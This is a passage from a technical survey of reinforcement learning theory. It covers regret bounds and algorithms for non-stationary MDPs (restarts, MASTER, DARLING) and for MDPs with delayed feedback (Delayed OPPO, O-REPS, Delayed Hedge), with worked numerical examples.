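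Computing b_Δ requires the drift in every epoch, but the learner can leave this bonus out. The bonus is the same for every state-action pair, so it has little effect on which action looks best. Without it, a Q-value can fall below the optimal one by up to 2(H−h+1)·b_Δ, but the proof gives the same rate despite this error. The learner still needs the total budget Δ to choose the number of epochs.

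### How often to restart

Frequent restarts waste time on relearning, and rare ones leave the learner with stale data. Suppose the T = HK steps are divided into E epochs of T/E steps each. Ignoring factors of H for now, relearning adds regret of about √(SA·T/E) per epoch and √(SATE) in total. In an epoch where the environment drifts by Δ_e, the learner can lose about Δ_e on each step. The Δ_e sum to at most Δ, so stale data add regret of about ΔT/E.

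The two costs are equal when E = (Δ²T/(SA))^(1/3), and each is then

(SAΔ)^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

The table shows the trade-off for SA = 50, Δ = 5 and a million steps.

| Epochs | Cost of relearning | Cost of stale data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 500,000 |
| 79 | 63,000 | 63,000 |
| 1,000 | 224,000 | 5,000 |

With H included, the best number of epochs is smaller by a factor of H^(2/3), which gives 17 epochs for H = 10. The dynamic regret of the algorithm described above is of order (SAΔ)^(1/3)·H^(5/3)·T^(2/3). A refined version reduces this to

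(SAΔ)^(1/3) · H · T^(2/3) = (SAΔ)^(1/3) · H^(5/3) · K^(2/3).

The refined version bases its bonuses on the variance of the recorded values instead of their range. It also learns a rough reference value for each state once, then estimates only the difference from that reference, which varies less than the value itself. In the example, where regret can be at most one million, these changes lower the bound from 2.9 million to 630,000. However, the theorem covers only very long runs. The learner fixes a state's reference value after a large constant times SAH⁶ visits to that state within one epoch, which is more than 50 million visits for this problem.

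Mao and colleagues also prove the first lower bound for this setting, (SAΔ)^(1/3)·H^(2/3)·T^(2/3). They divide the run into segments and give each segment a new MDP that is hard to learn and unrelated to the previous one. The budget limits how much these MDPs can differ. In the example, again ignoring H, 79 segments allow a difference of 5/79 ≈ 0.063 at each change. A learner needs about SA/0.063² ≈ 12,600 steps to detect a difference that small, and by then the segment is over.

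The upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H^(1/3), or about 2.2 for episodes of ten steps. Mao and colleagues suspect that the lower bound is too low, because the construction they used to prove it changes all steps of an episode in the same way and makes no use of changes within the episode.

They apply the algorithm to two problems in which the drift has a known source. In the first, two learners work on a shared task and can't see each other's actions, so each experiences the other's learning as drift. If the partner changes its policy at no more than order T^β combinations of state and step, where β is below 1, the regret is of order T^((2+β)/3). In the second, each episode is the sales life of one product in a series, such as successive phone models, and Δ measures how much demand differs between products. A shop that sells out never learns how many more customers would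 have bought the product, so it can't calculate the cost of its lost sales. Adding the penalty for one lost sale times the total demand to each reward cancels the unobserved part and raises the expected rewards of all actions by the same amount.

### How it performs in simulations

Mao and colleagues test RestartQ-UCB on a variant of the combination lock with either abrupt or gradual changes. They average the results over 30 runs and compare three other methods:

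- the same Q-learning algorithm without restarts,
- a method that restarts but explores only by occasionally picking a random action (epsilon-greedy),
- LSVI-UCB-Restart, which combines restarts with optimistic regression for linear MDPs.

In the environment with abrupt changes, RestartQ-UCB collects 1.36 times as much reward as Q-learning without restarts and 2.52 times as much as epsilon-greedy, so restarts and systematic exploration both matter. LSVI-UCB-Restart collects almost the same reward as RestartQ-UCB, but RestartQ-UCB takes only 0.18% of the computation time. The time comparison favours RestartQ-UCB because the regression in LSVI-UCB-Restart has to use a separate feature for every state-action pair. Mao and colleagues point out that LSVI-UCB-Restart could be much faster on a problem with few features.

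### Windows, forgetting and linear MDPs

A learner can also forget gradually. A sliding window keeps only the most recent observations, while exponential forgetting multiplies the weight of each observation by a factor just below 1 after every episode. With a factor of 0.99, an observation from 100 episodes ago has a weight of 0.37. Like restarts, both methods need tuning to the speed of the drift. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) found that when a learner estimates transitions from a window, data from different times can combine into a model in which moving between two states looks almost impossible. They widened the confidence intervals to prevent this, and their algorithm's regret in continuing tasks grows like Δ^(1/4)·T^(3/4).

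For linear MDPs with d features, Mao and colleagues list a rate of d^(4/3)·Δ^(1/3)·H^(4/3)·T^(2/3) for restarts and d^(5/4)·Δ^(1/4)·H^(5/4)·T^(3/4) for exponential forgetting. The restart rate gets much worse if the learner doesn't know the drift in each epoch. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) report that several linear bandit papers claiming T^(2/3) for windows or forgetting share a flaw in their proofs, and that the corrected rate is T^(3/4). A later paper on forgetting, *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* (2026), analyses regression with weighted observations and isolates the error caused by drift.

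### Learning the right pace

In practice nobody knows Δ in advance. Cheung and colleagues address this with Bandit-over-RL, which treats the algorithm's possible settings as arms in a bandit problem. Mao and colleagues calculate that this method would have regret of order S^(2/3)·A^(1/2)·Δ^(1/4)·H·T^(3/4) in episodic problems, and they propose their own version, Double-Restart Q-UCB.

1. The learner divides the run into phases of √(HT) episodes.
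2. At the start of a phase, EXP3.P, a variant of exponential weights for bandit feedback, picks one of several candidate values for the number of epochs.
3. The learner runs RestartQ-UCB at that pace for the whole phase.
4. The total reward of the phase becomes the bandit algorithm's reward for its choice.

With a million steps and ten steps per episode, a phase lasts 3,162 episodes, so EXP3.P has 32 phases in which to choose among ten candidate paces. The choice requires an algorithm for adversarial rewards because the best pace can change arbitrarily between phases.

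Learning the pace of change adds (HT)^(3/4) to the regret of RestartQ-UCB. The total reward in a phase of W episodes can reach HW, and a bandit algorithm that treats each of the K/W phases as one round has regret of about √(K/W) times that maximum. The added regret is therefore about HW·√(K/W) = H√(KW), which equals (HT)^(3/4) when W = √(HT). Shorter phases would reduce this term, but the learner restarts at the beginning of every phase, so it would spend more time relearning.

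The extra term grows faster with T, but in the running example it becomes larger than the other term only after about 4 × 10¹² steps. In that example, the extra term is 178,000 and the other is 630,000. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) uses the same technique to tune a method that learns a policy and a value function together for continuing tasks.

### Detecting changes with several copies

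A learner could also watch for changes and restart only when it finds one. This helps most when changes are abrupt and rare. Let K be the number of episodes and L the number of stretches without a change. With E evenly spaced restarts, relearning adds about √(KE) to the regret, and each change can spoil the rest of an epoch, which adds up to LK/E in total. The best choice of E gives regret of about L^(1/3)·K^(2/3). A learner that restarted exactly at the changes would have regret of only about √(LK). With a million episodes and six stretches, these rates are about 18,200 and 2,400.

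A learner that has settled on one option gets no information about the others. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) examines this problem in a bandit setting where one hidden option may improve once. It derives how much regret a learner must incur after such a change to keep its regret below a given level when nothing changes. Adding a change detector to an algorithm with logarithmic regret is not enough, because that algorithm tries the other options too rarely.

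MASTER, Wei and Luo's method, solves this by running many copies of an ordinary optimistic algorithm for different lengths of time. Each copy must produce an optimistic estimate of the best reward currently available.

1. The learner plans a block of 2^n episodes and divides it into slots of every length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^n.
2. It schedules one copy for the whole block. For each shorter slot, it tosses a biased coin to decide whether to start a new copy there. The probability is about √(2^m/2^n) for a slot of 2^m episodes.
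3. In every episode, it follows the copy with the shortest slot among those scheduled for that moment. Only this copy learns from the episode, and the others pause.
4. It restarts if a copy has earned clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block.
5. It also restarts if the rewards since the start of the block are clearly lower than the copies predicted.
6. If neither happens, the next block is twice as long.

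A block of 1,024 episodes has 64 slots of 16 episodes each. A short copy runs in each slot with probability 1/8, so about eight run in the block. Short copies can detect large changes quickly, but smaller changes take a longer copy to detect.

In the two-step example with rewards, suppose the learner goes left and earns 0.8 on average. If the rewards of x and y swap, it earns 0.2, and the test in step 5 can detect the drop. If instead only y's reward changes, rising to 1.2, a learner that mostly goes left may not detect that right has become better. A new copy of the learner tries both directions again, so the test in step 4 may detect the improvement.

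Ignoring S, A and H, Wei and Luo give MASTER a dynamic regret of

min{ √(LK), Δ^(1/3)·K^(2/3) + √K },

and the learner needs to know neither L nor Δ. Both rates are optimal in K even for a learner that does know them. The bound also covers the corrupted episodes of the previous sections, since C of them cause at most 2C changes. For linear MDPs, MASTER avoids the flaw in the earlier proofs because it needs the copies to perform well only while the environment is nearly constant.

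Mao and colleagues raise two objections to MASTER. With Q-learning as the base algorithm, MASTER's rate contains H^(5/3)·T^(2/3), compared with H·T^(2/3) for RestartQ-UCB, and variance-based bonuses can't close this gap. MASTER also has to store many copies of the base algorithm and switch among them constantly.

### Can the tests ever fire?

A more serious objection concerns the thresholds of the two tests. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) show in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that they are too high for any realistic run. The test for unexpectedly high rewards compares two numbers between 0 and 1, so their difference can't exceed 1. Its threshold, however, is at least

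54 · (log₂ K + 1) · ln(K/δ) / √K.

For a million episodes, this threshold is more than 15. Even in the most favourable case, it falls to 1 only at about 1.24 billion episodes. The threshold for unexpectedly low rewards is a third as high, so by the same calculation that test could fire from about 80 million episodes. With the constants Wei and Luo propose for a two-option bandit problem, both tests can work only if there are at least 143 billion rounds.

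In shorter runs, MASTER therefore restarts only on its random schedule, whatever the environment does. Its regret bound is also uninformative until about 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds because, with constants and logarithms included, it exceeds the largest possible regret. In simulations of bandit problems with abrupt changes, methods from the statistical change-detection literature consistently beat MASTER.

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) go further and claim that the proof of MASTER's regret bound contains an error. The proof uses the probability that a new copy starts in an episode, given that no test has yet ended the block. They object that this condition changes the probability, because the end of the block depends on the same coin tosses that decide which copies start. That argument isn't conclusive by itself, because whether a block has lasted until a particular episode depends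 only on copies that started earlier, and the toss for a new copy is independent of those. They also argue that the probability is wrong without the condition, and they know of no way to repair the proof.

This claim has so far appeared in only one preprint, so MASTER's bounds are best regarded as disputed. Other work depends on them. For example, *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its guarantee by showing that a transformer can imitate MASTER.

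### Probing for changes

Gerogiannis and colleagues propose DARLING as an alternative to MASTER. DARLING tests for changes in the rewards and transitions themselves, whereas MASTER monitors the learner's performance.

1. The learner runs an ordinary algorithm with optimal regret for fixed environments.
2. At regular intervals it inserts a probing episode, in which it picks every action uniformly at random. It uses the results only to detect changes.
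3. For every state, action and step it keeps a list of the rewards it observed while probing. For every possible next state it also keeps a list of ones and zeros, which records whether that state followed.
4. It tests whether the mean of any list has shifted. The test compares how well a single mean fits the list with how well two means and a break between them fit.
5. If any test fires, it restarts the algorithm and empties all the lists.

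The same paper proves the first regret lower bound for abrupt changes in episodic MDPs, √(H³SALK). The proof uses a different hard MDP in each stretch, and each one adds √(H³SA·K/L) to the regret. DARLING matches this bound up to logarithms if random actions reach every state at every step with at least some fixed positive probability and the changes are far enough apart for the tests to detect each one. The first condition is hard to meet in a combination lock, where random actions almost never reach the last good state.

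The second condition is also stricter than it may appear. For a million episodes of 10 steps, with 10 states and 5 actions, a learner following the theorem's formula initially probes in about one episode in 17,000. Each probing episode visits the least likely state-action pair at a given step with probability at most 1/50. If only that pair changes, the learner waits about 850,000 episodes on average for one new observation of it. DARLING's guarantee, like MASTER's, therefore becomes meaningful only in extremely long runs.

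The table gives the rates for K episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Must know Δ | Drift within a budget Δ | L constant stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB | Yes | (SAΔ)^(1/3)·H^(5/3)·K^(2/3) | – |
| Double-Restart Q-UCB | No | (SAΔ)^(1/3)·H^(5/3)·K^(2/3) + H^(3/2)·K^(3/4) | – |
| MASTER with Q-learning (disputed) | No | (SAΔ)^(1/3)·H^(7/3)·K^(2/3) | √(H⁵SALK) |
| DARLING (with its two assumptions) | No | – | √(H³SALK) |
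| Lower bound | | (SAΔ)^(1/3)·H^(4/3)·K^(2/3) | √(H³SALK) |

In experiments on five tabular and five linear problems, DARLING collects more reward than all its competitors, including MASTER and RestartQ-UCB, even under gradual drift. It takes about a millisecond per episode. The runs last 50,000 episodes, and in the hardest setting the environment changes 659 times on average, or once every 76 episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost none of these tests meet their assumptions. For the problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, their formula would give only about 21 probing episodes in such a run, far too few to detect such frequent changes. Some of DARLING's advantage may therefore come from the base algorithm.

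### Keeping part of what was learned

RestartQ-UCB discards all learned information at fixed times, even if little has changed. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, propose three less wasteful kinds of restart.

A partial restart raises each Q-value only as far as the drift could have raised the optimal one. The increase is at most Δ_r + ½·Δ_p·V, where V is the largest optimal Q-value at any later step. Suppose a learned Q-value at the first of ten steps is 1, V is also 1, and the rewards have drifted by 0.2 and the transitions by 0.4. The partial restart sets the Q-value to 1.4, while a full restart would set it to 10. A partial restart helps most when rewards are rare, because the true values are then far below the maximum. The method needs the variation budgets, and it assumes that no learned Q-value has fallen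 below the lowest optimal value of the epoch.

With adaptive restarts, the learner restarts only when it expects to gain more reward than by continuing. It sets the length of a window to the number of episodes it needed at the start to settle on a policy, and compares the total reward of the initial window, the best one so far and the most recent one. If these totals are 10, 50 and 45 and there is time for 20 more windows, continuing would earn about 20 × 45 = 900 and restarting about 10 + 19 × 50 = 960, so the learner restarts. With only five windows left, the totals are 225 and 210, so it continues. This rule reacts only to a fall in the learner's own reward, so it can miss an improvement that its current policy doesn't encounter.

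A selective restart combines the two ideas. When the learner finds a change at some state, it adjusts only the Q-values along the path that led there.

In the experiments, the new methods reduce dynamic regret relative to RestartQ-UCB by up to 74% in randomly generated MDPs and up to 91% in a combination lock. These reductions show how much extra regret a schedule designed for the worst case can incur in a particular environment, but they are not regret bounds.

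### The cost of updating a solution

Restarting can be reasonable even when only one transition has changed. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) prove in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* that a planner can't always update its solution quickly, even if it knows exactly what changed. In their model, an adversary repeatedly picks one state-action pair and moves some probability from one next state to another. After each change, the planner must report the approximate value of the best policy.

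Each update takes, on average, time on the order of nearly SAH. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is about a million operations to handle a change to a single state-action pair. Re-solving the whole problem by dynamic programming takes about the same time if every pair has only a few possible next states. The lower bound holds even if the planner only has to distinguish a best value above H/4 from one below H/100. It relies on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that no algorithm for logical satisfiability problems is much faster than trying every combination of truth values.

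Adding a new action is easier, because it can only raise the optimal values. The update time then depends on H and the required accuracy but not on the number of states.

Papadimitriou and Peng conclude that restarting may be better than updating. But their theorem is about computation, and it assumes the planner already knows the new transition probabilities. A learner has to discover them from experience, and the experiments with partial restarts suggest that old data about the unchanged parts of the environment can still save it many episodes.

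## Delayed feedback when all costs are eventually revealed

In the settings so far, the learner sees the results of an episode as soon as it ends, but in practice they often arrive later. A shop may wait days to learn whether a customer buys a recommended product, and serve many other customers in the meantime. Lancewicki and colleagues published the first regret bounds for MDPs with such delays. With full-information feedback, their regret bound grows like √(K+D), where K is the number of episodes and D is the total delay, so the delay raises the bound about as much as D more episodes would.

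In the model of Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, an oblivious adversary chooses the costs and the delays, while the transition function is fixed but unknown. The feedback from episode k arrives d^k episodes late, or never if the run ends first. The learner doesn't know the delays in advance, and they have no upper limit and can depend on the costs. For example, a shop hears about a purchase at once, but has to wait a long time to be sure that a customer won't buy. They point out that a model that draws costs and delays from fixed distributions leaves out such dependencies.

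If only the costs are delayed, the learner still observes which states it visited at the end of each episode, so it can update its estimates of the transitions on time. If the trajectories are delayed too, these updates must wait. This can happen when a separate computer calculates the policy for a robot with little computing power and receives the robot's trajectories late.

### Late feedback and late observation

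Even with delayed trajectories, the policy can choose each action based on the current state. The problem is much harder if the state is also observed late. Suppose x and y in the two-step example require different actions, and the learner observes each state one step late. It then has to choose its second action without knowing which state it is in.

The standard remedy is to treat the last observed state, together with all the actions taken since, as the state of a larger MDP. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) uses this construction for a fixed delay. The larger MDP preserves the optimal solutions, so ordinary algorithms work on it unchanged. Each reward has to arrive together with the state it belongs to, because a reward that arrived before its state could reveal something about that hidden state.

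But the number of combinations is S·A^d for a delay of d steps. With 10 states, 5 actions and a delay of 10 steps, that is about 98 million. *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* proves that planning with a constant delay is computationally hard in general, and Lancewicki and colleagues cite a 2009 version of the paper for the claim that planning takes time exponential in the delay. Some special cases are easier, such as deterministic dynamics, where the learner can work out the current state from the last one it saw and the actions it has taken since.

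*Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) studies actions that take effect several steps after the learner chooses them. Adding the pending actions to the state leads to exponential complexity, but the policy doesn't need this larger state space because deterministic Markov policies on the original states are sufficient.

### Running parallel copies

Delayed feedback doesn't make planning harder, and the learner can handle it simply by running d_max + 1 copies of an ordinary algorithm in turn, where d_max is the largest delay. If every delay is three episodes, there are four copies, and the first one plays episodes 1, 5, 9 and so on. The feedback from episode 1 arrives at the end of episode 4, before that copy plays again in episode 5.

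Each copy plays K/(d_max + 1) episodes without any effective delay. Adding up the regret of all the copies, using the undelayed bound for UC-O-REPS or UOB-REPS, gives a total of order

H²S√(AK(d_max + 1)) + H²S²A·(d_max + 1).

If all delays are equal, K(d_max + 1) is the same as K + D, so the dependence on K and D is good. But a single long delay can make the bound useless. Suppose there are 10,000 episodes, the feedback from the first arrives only at the end, and all other feedback is immediate. Then √(K+D) is about 141, while √(K·d_max) is about 10,000. The learner would run 10,000 copies that play one episode each, so none would learn anything.

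Other drawbacks are that the learner must know d_max in advance and store all the copies. The delay also multiplies the factor S√A, whereas the optimal bandit rate for a fixed delay d, √((A+d)K), only adds the delay to the number of actions. Lancewicki and colleagues attribute this rate to Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2016).

### Delayed OPPO

Delayed OPPO runs a single copy of optimistic proximal policy optimization (OPPO), a method for immediate feedback, and updates it with whatever feedback has arrived. With full information, each episode goes as follows.

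1. The learner plays its current policy π^k.
2. It collects all the feedback that arrives at the end of the episode, which may come from several earlier episodes or from none. It updates its confidence set with every trajectory it has received.
3. For each episode j whose costs have just arrived, it calculates a Q-function by working backwards through the steps. It uses the costs of episode j, the policy π^j that it played at the time, and the transitions in the current confidence set that make the expected cost lowest.
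4. It adds up these Q-functions, multiplies each action's probability by exp(−η × the sum), and normalizes.

Suppose the learner in the two-step example knows the transitions, x costs 1 in every episode, η is 0.5, and all feedback is three episodes late. The learner goes left with probability 0.5 in the first four episodes. The costs of episode 1 then arrive, and the probability of going left falls to 0.43 for episode 5.

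The running time doesn't depend on the delays, but the learner has to keep each old policy until the corresponding costs arrive.

### Comparison with a learner that has no delay

Because of the delay, the learner's policy reflects only some of the past Q-functions. The proof compares it with an imaginary learner that has all of them, an idea from György and Joulani's work on bandits. In episode k the imaginary learner plays

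π̄_h(a|s) ∝ exp(−η · Σ_{j≤k} Q_h^j(s,a)).

The sum includes episode k itself, so this learner sees one episode ahead. In the fourth episode of the example, it goes left with probability 0.23 and has an expected cost of 0.34, while the real learner's is still 0.5.

Because the imaginary learner knows the next costs, its regret at each state is at most ln A/η, without the usual term that grows with K. The remaining step is to bound how much worse the real learner does.

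The two policies differ only by the missing Q-functions, which are those of episode k and of earlier episodes whose feedback hasn't arrived. Including them multiplies the weight of action a by exp(−η × their sum), which is at least 1 − η × their sum. It also lowers the normalizing total, because Q-values are never negative. The imaginary learner's probability for a is therefore at least (1 − η × the sum of the missing Q-functions) times the real learner's. Since Q-values are at most H, the real learner loses at most ηH² per missing Q-function in each episode.

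Episode j counts as missing d^j + 1 times, once when the learner plays it and once for each episode of delay. Over the whole run, this adds up to K + D. With a delay of three, for example, four Q-functions are missing in a typical episode, and the total is about 4K. Summing over the H steps gives a regret of order

H ln A/η + ηH³(K+D),

which is H²√(K+D) for η = 1/(H√(K+D)), ignoring logarithms.

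If the transitions are unknown, errors in estimating them add to the regret. When only the costs are delayed, this term is the same as without delay, and Lancewicki and colleagues bound it by H^(3/2)·S√(AK). Their bound is smaller than the rate of UC-O-REPS by a factor of √H because they use a variance-based analysis of the errors. The delay adds only H²√D, with no factor of S or A.

### When the trajectories are late too

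Late trajectories mean that the learner explores without seeing the results. A straightforward analysis gives H²S√(A(K+D)), in which the delay again multiplies S√A.

Lancewicki and colleagues improve this by separating early visits from later ones. At most d_max visits to a state-action pair can lack feedback at any time. If d_max is 100, then after 150 visits the learner may have feedback from only 50, which makes its estimation error 73% larger than without delay. After 1,100 visits, it has feedback from at least 1,000, and the error is at most 5% larger. The delay therefore matters only for roughly the first 2d_max visits to each pair and adds at most order H²SA·d_max to the regret.

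The factor A arises because an optimistic learner keeps choosing the same action until it gets feedback. It can repeat a bad action for d_max visits before feedback arrives, and may then do the same with the next action. With 5 actions and a delay of 100, this can waste 500 visits. Lancewicki and colleagues found the same problem in bandits in an earlier paper on UCB, the standard optimistic method.

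The remedy is explicit exploration. Until the learner has received feedback from about 2d_max·ln(HSA/δ) visits to a state at a given step, it picks actions there uniformly at random, so it waits for feedback on all the actions at once instead of on each in turn. Ignoring logarithms, the random choices affect at most about HS·d_max episodes. Each adds at most H to the regret, so the extra term falls to H²S·d_max. The learner doesn't use these episodes to update its policy.

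Late trajectories do no additional harm if feedback arrives in episode order, as it does with a fixed delay. By the time the learner calculates the Q-function of an episode, it has the trajectories of all earlier episodes, just as it would without delay. The learner can then match the lower bound on the delay term even without explicit exploration.

### Ignoring very late feedback

The term H²S·d_max is large if even one episode reports very late. The learner can avoid this by ignoring all feedback that is more than β episodes late, a technique from bandits called skipping. The largest delay that affects the algorithm is then β. At most D/β episodes can exceed this delay, because their delays add up to no more than D, and each costs at most H. The two costs add up to

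H²Sβ + HD/β,

and β = √(D/(HS)) reduces the sum to order H^(3/2)·√(SD).

In the case with one late episode out of 10,000, the threshold is about three episodes for a problem with 10 steps and 100 states. The learner ignores the late episode and loses at most 10 on it. With full information and immediate trajectories, the learner doesn't need to skip any episodes, because the bound for late costs depends only on D.

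The learning rate and the threshold still depend on K and D, which the learner may not know. At the end of each episode, it can count how many episodes are awaiting feedback and add that number to a running total. An episode whose feedback arrives after d^k episodes adds exactly d^k to this total, and one still awaiting feedback adds its delay so far. The total therefore never exceeds D. Whenever the number of episodes played plus this total passes the next power of two, the learner restarts with new parameters. It restarts about log₂(K+D) times, so the regret rates stay the same.

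With bandit feedback, the number of episodes needs a larger weight in this sum. When Lancewicki and colleagues apply the corrected rule to ordinary bandit problems, they get the optimal regret of √(AK) + √D for unknown K and D. Bistritz and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that a method of this kind could achieve this regret.

### Occupancy measures and the lower bounds

Delayed O-REPS sums the cost functions that have just arrived and takes one mirror-descent step over the occupancy measures. The proof first bounds the regret as if the learner had played episode k with the occupancy measure it held when that episode's costs arrived. This regret is of order H/η + ηHK, as without delay. The learner actually played an older occupancy measure, but each arriving cost function moves the measure by at most about ηH, so the difference adds at most order ηHD. With η = 1/√(K+D), the total is of order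 H√(K+D), a factor of H smaller than Delayed OPPO's bound.

This improvement again requires the computationally demanding projection. The analysis also doesn't extend to bandit feedback, because the estimated costs can be so large that the proof would have to bound the ratio between successive occupancy measures, which have no simple formula.

No algorithm can avoid a regret term of order H√D. Suppose every delay is d, so the total delay over K episodes is D = dK, and the adversary draws a cost function at random and keeps it for d episodes before drawing another. The feedback from each block arrives only after the block has ended, so the learner can't use it within that block. It therefore faces the equivalent of K/d rounds of an undelayed problem with costs d times as large. Regret over K/d rounds with ordinary costs is at least of order √(K/d), so the total is at least of order d·√(K/d)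 = √(dK) = √D. With H steps per episode, this becomes H√D.

The table omits logarithms and terms that don't grow with K or D from the bounds. Lancewicki and colleagues drop some smaller terms by assuming that S is at least A and at least H².

| Setting | Delayed O-REPS | Delayed OPPO | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information, known transitions | H√(K+D) | H²√(K+D) | H√(K+D) |
| Full information, late costs | H^(3/2)·S√(AK) + H√D | H^(3/2)·S√(AK) + H²√D | H^(3/2)·√(SAK) + H√D |
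| Full information, late trajectories | H²S√(AK) + H^(3/2)·√(SD) | H²S√(AK) + H^(3/2)·√(SD) | H^(3/2)·√(SAK) + H√D |
| Bandit feedback, known transitions | – | HS√A·K^(2/3) + H²D^(2/3) | H√(SAK) + H√D |
| Bandit feedback, unknown transitions | – | HS√A·K^(2/3) + H²D^(2/3) | H^(3/2)·√(SAK) + H√D |

For 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and 100 million episodes, the first term of the regret bound for late costs is about 71 million. If every episode's costs arrive 100 episodes late, the delay adds 1 million to the bound for Delayed O-REPS and 10 million to the bound for Delayed OPPO. The bound for parallel copies is about 2.2 billion, more than twice the largest possible regret.

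With full information and delayed costs, Delayed O-REPS matches the lower bound except for a factor of √S in the first term, which comes from learning the transitions. Later work has removed this factor when feedback is immediate. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, credit Tiapkin and colleagues (2025) with a rate that converts to H⁴√(SAK), and VOPO has since reached H²√(SAK).

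Delays are more harmful under bandit feedback because an estimated Q-value can be as large as H/γ, where γ is the constant in the denominator of the cost estimates, so the missing Q-functions can change the policy much more. In the example above, the bandit bound is about 950 million, barely below the largest possible regret of 1 billion. Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues later replaced the (K+D)^(2/3) rate with √(K+D). For late costs and immediate trajectories, Kulkarni and colleagues have a bound of H³√(SAK) + H³√D in the present notation. This bound is the first with the optimal dependence on S, A, K and D together. Even without delays, its rate is below the H²S√(AK) of UOB-REPS whenever S exceeds H². Kulkarni and colleagues leave late trajectories to future work.

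The H√D lower bound depends on costs that keep changing. If the costs of each episode come from one fixed distribution, old feedback remains useful however late it arrives. An optimistic algorithm with explicit exploration then has regret of order H²S√(AK) + H²S·d_max, even with bandit feedback and late trajectories. For a fixed d_max, the delay term doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

### Experiments in a grid world

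Lancewicki and colleagues test Delayed OPPO on a 10 × 10 grid. The learner starts in one corner and has 50 steps to reach the opposite corner. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.9, and otherwise in a random one. Each step has a cost of 1 until the learner reaches the goal, so even the best policy has a total cost of at least 18 per episode. The delays are random with a mean of 10 episodes, and the longest delay in a run of 500 episodes is about 60 episodes.

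The experiments compare Delayed OPPO with two other ways of using the same base algorithm. Parallel-OPPO runs d_max + 1 copies in turn. Pipeline-OPPO runs one copy but holds back all feedback until it is exactly d_max episodes old, which turns variable delays into a fixed one. All three methods use full-information feedback and a learning rate of 0.1.

Delayed OPPO has a much lower average cost than both alternatives. Parallel-OPPO doesn't improve visibly during the run, which is unsurprising because each of its roughly 60 copies runs for only about eight episodes. When walls in the grid make the route more complicated, all the methods take longer to learn, but Delayed OPPO still has the lowest average cost.

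In another test, the mean delay is 2 episodes, the longest is about 15, and the run lasts 2,000 episodes. Pipeline-OPPO does well because it waits only about 15 episodes for its first feedback, but Delayed OPPO still does better. If some feedback never arrived, for example because a network lost it, both alternatives would stop working, while Delayed OPPO would miss only the feedback from those episodes.

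The costs in these experiments never change, and the delays don't depend on them, so the experiments don't test the adversarial setting that the theory covers. The regret bound is also uninformative for runs this short. For the grid with 500 episodes, its first term is about 1.6 million, while the largest possible regret is 25,000. The experiments do support the practical case for using feedback as soon as it arrives.

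## Delayed bandit feedback

With full information, a cost function that arrives late is still exact. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the costs on its own path and has to estimate the rest. If its policy changes before the feedback arrives, an estimate that would have been harmless on time can distort the new policy. In 2022, Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues found three ways to reach regret of order √(K+D) despite this problem. Later papers have reduced the factors multiplying √D and, most recently, the one multiplying √K.

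### How a delay amplifies noise

O-REPS tolerates noisy estimates for rare pairs because the noise term multiplies the squared estimate by the pair's small visit probability. For the earlier pair with a cost of 1 and a visit probability of 0.01, the noise term was 0.01 × 100² = 100 on a visit, or 1 per episode on average. With delay, the multiplier is the visit probability at the time of the update. If that has risen to 0.2, the noise term is 0.2 × 100² = 2,000 on a visit, or 20 per episode on average.

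A delay of d episodes multiplies a cost estimate's average contribution to the regret bound by q^{k+d}(s,a)/q^k(s,a). This ratio kept the analysis of Delayed O-REPS from covering bandit feedback. In bandit problems, theorists have used the explicit formula of exponential weights to bound the ratio by a constant. For occupancy measures, Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues consider it unclear whether the ratio stays bounded.

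In a bandit problem, the probabilities of the options sum to one, so raising the cost of one option makes all the others more likely. In an MDP, raising the cost of one state-action pair can also make other pairs less likely. If the cost of one action in state y rises, a learner in the two-step example may go to y less often and therefore take the other actions in y less often.

### Treating every policy as an option

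Delayed Hedge gets the explicit formula back by running exponential weights over all A^(HS) deterministic policies. Each episode goes as follows.

1. The learner draws a policy from its current distribution and plays it.
2. When the costs of an earlier episode arrive, it estimates the cost of every state-action pair as in UOB-REPS. The upper occupancy bound now covers the random draw of a policy as well as the policy's own path.
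3. It computes what each policy would have paid under these estimates and the observed transition frequencies.
4. It lowers the weight of each policy according to its estimated cost and raises it according to a bonus. The bonus measures how far the policy's occupancy measure could be from the one that the observed frequencies imply.

The proof again compares the learner with an imaginary one that has no delay. With A^(HS) policies, the imaginary learner's regret is at most about HS/η, ignoring logarithms. The real learner loses another ηH²(SAK+D). Choosing η to balance these terms, and adding the regret from learning the transitions, gives

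H²S√(AK) + H^(3/2)·√(SD)

with high probability. This was the first bound of order √(K+D) for delayed bandit feedback, but the number of policies again makes the algorithm impractical.

### Keeping the standard estimator

Delayed UOB-FTRL is efficient, and only its analysis is new. It uses the same cost estimates as UOB-REPS. Before each episode, it uses follow the regularized leader (FTRL) to pick the occupancy measure that minimizes the sum of all estimated costs received so far plus an entropy penalty.

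To avoid the ratio of visit probabilities, the proof bounds the effect of each missing episode by η times a product of two sums. One adds up the current episode's cost estimates over all state-action pairs, and the other does the same for the missing episode. Each estimate averages at most 1, so each sum averages at most HSA. Over the whole run, the delays therefore add at most about ηH²S²A²D. Balancing this against H/η gives an expected regret of order

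H²S√(AK) + HSA√(HD).

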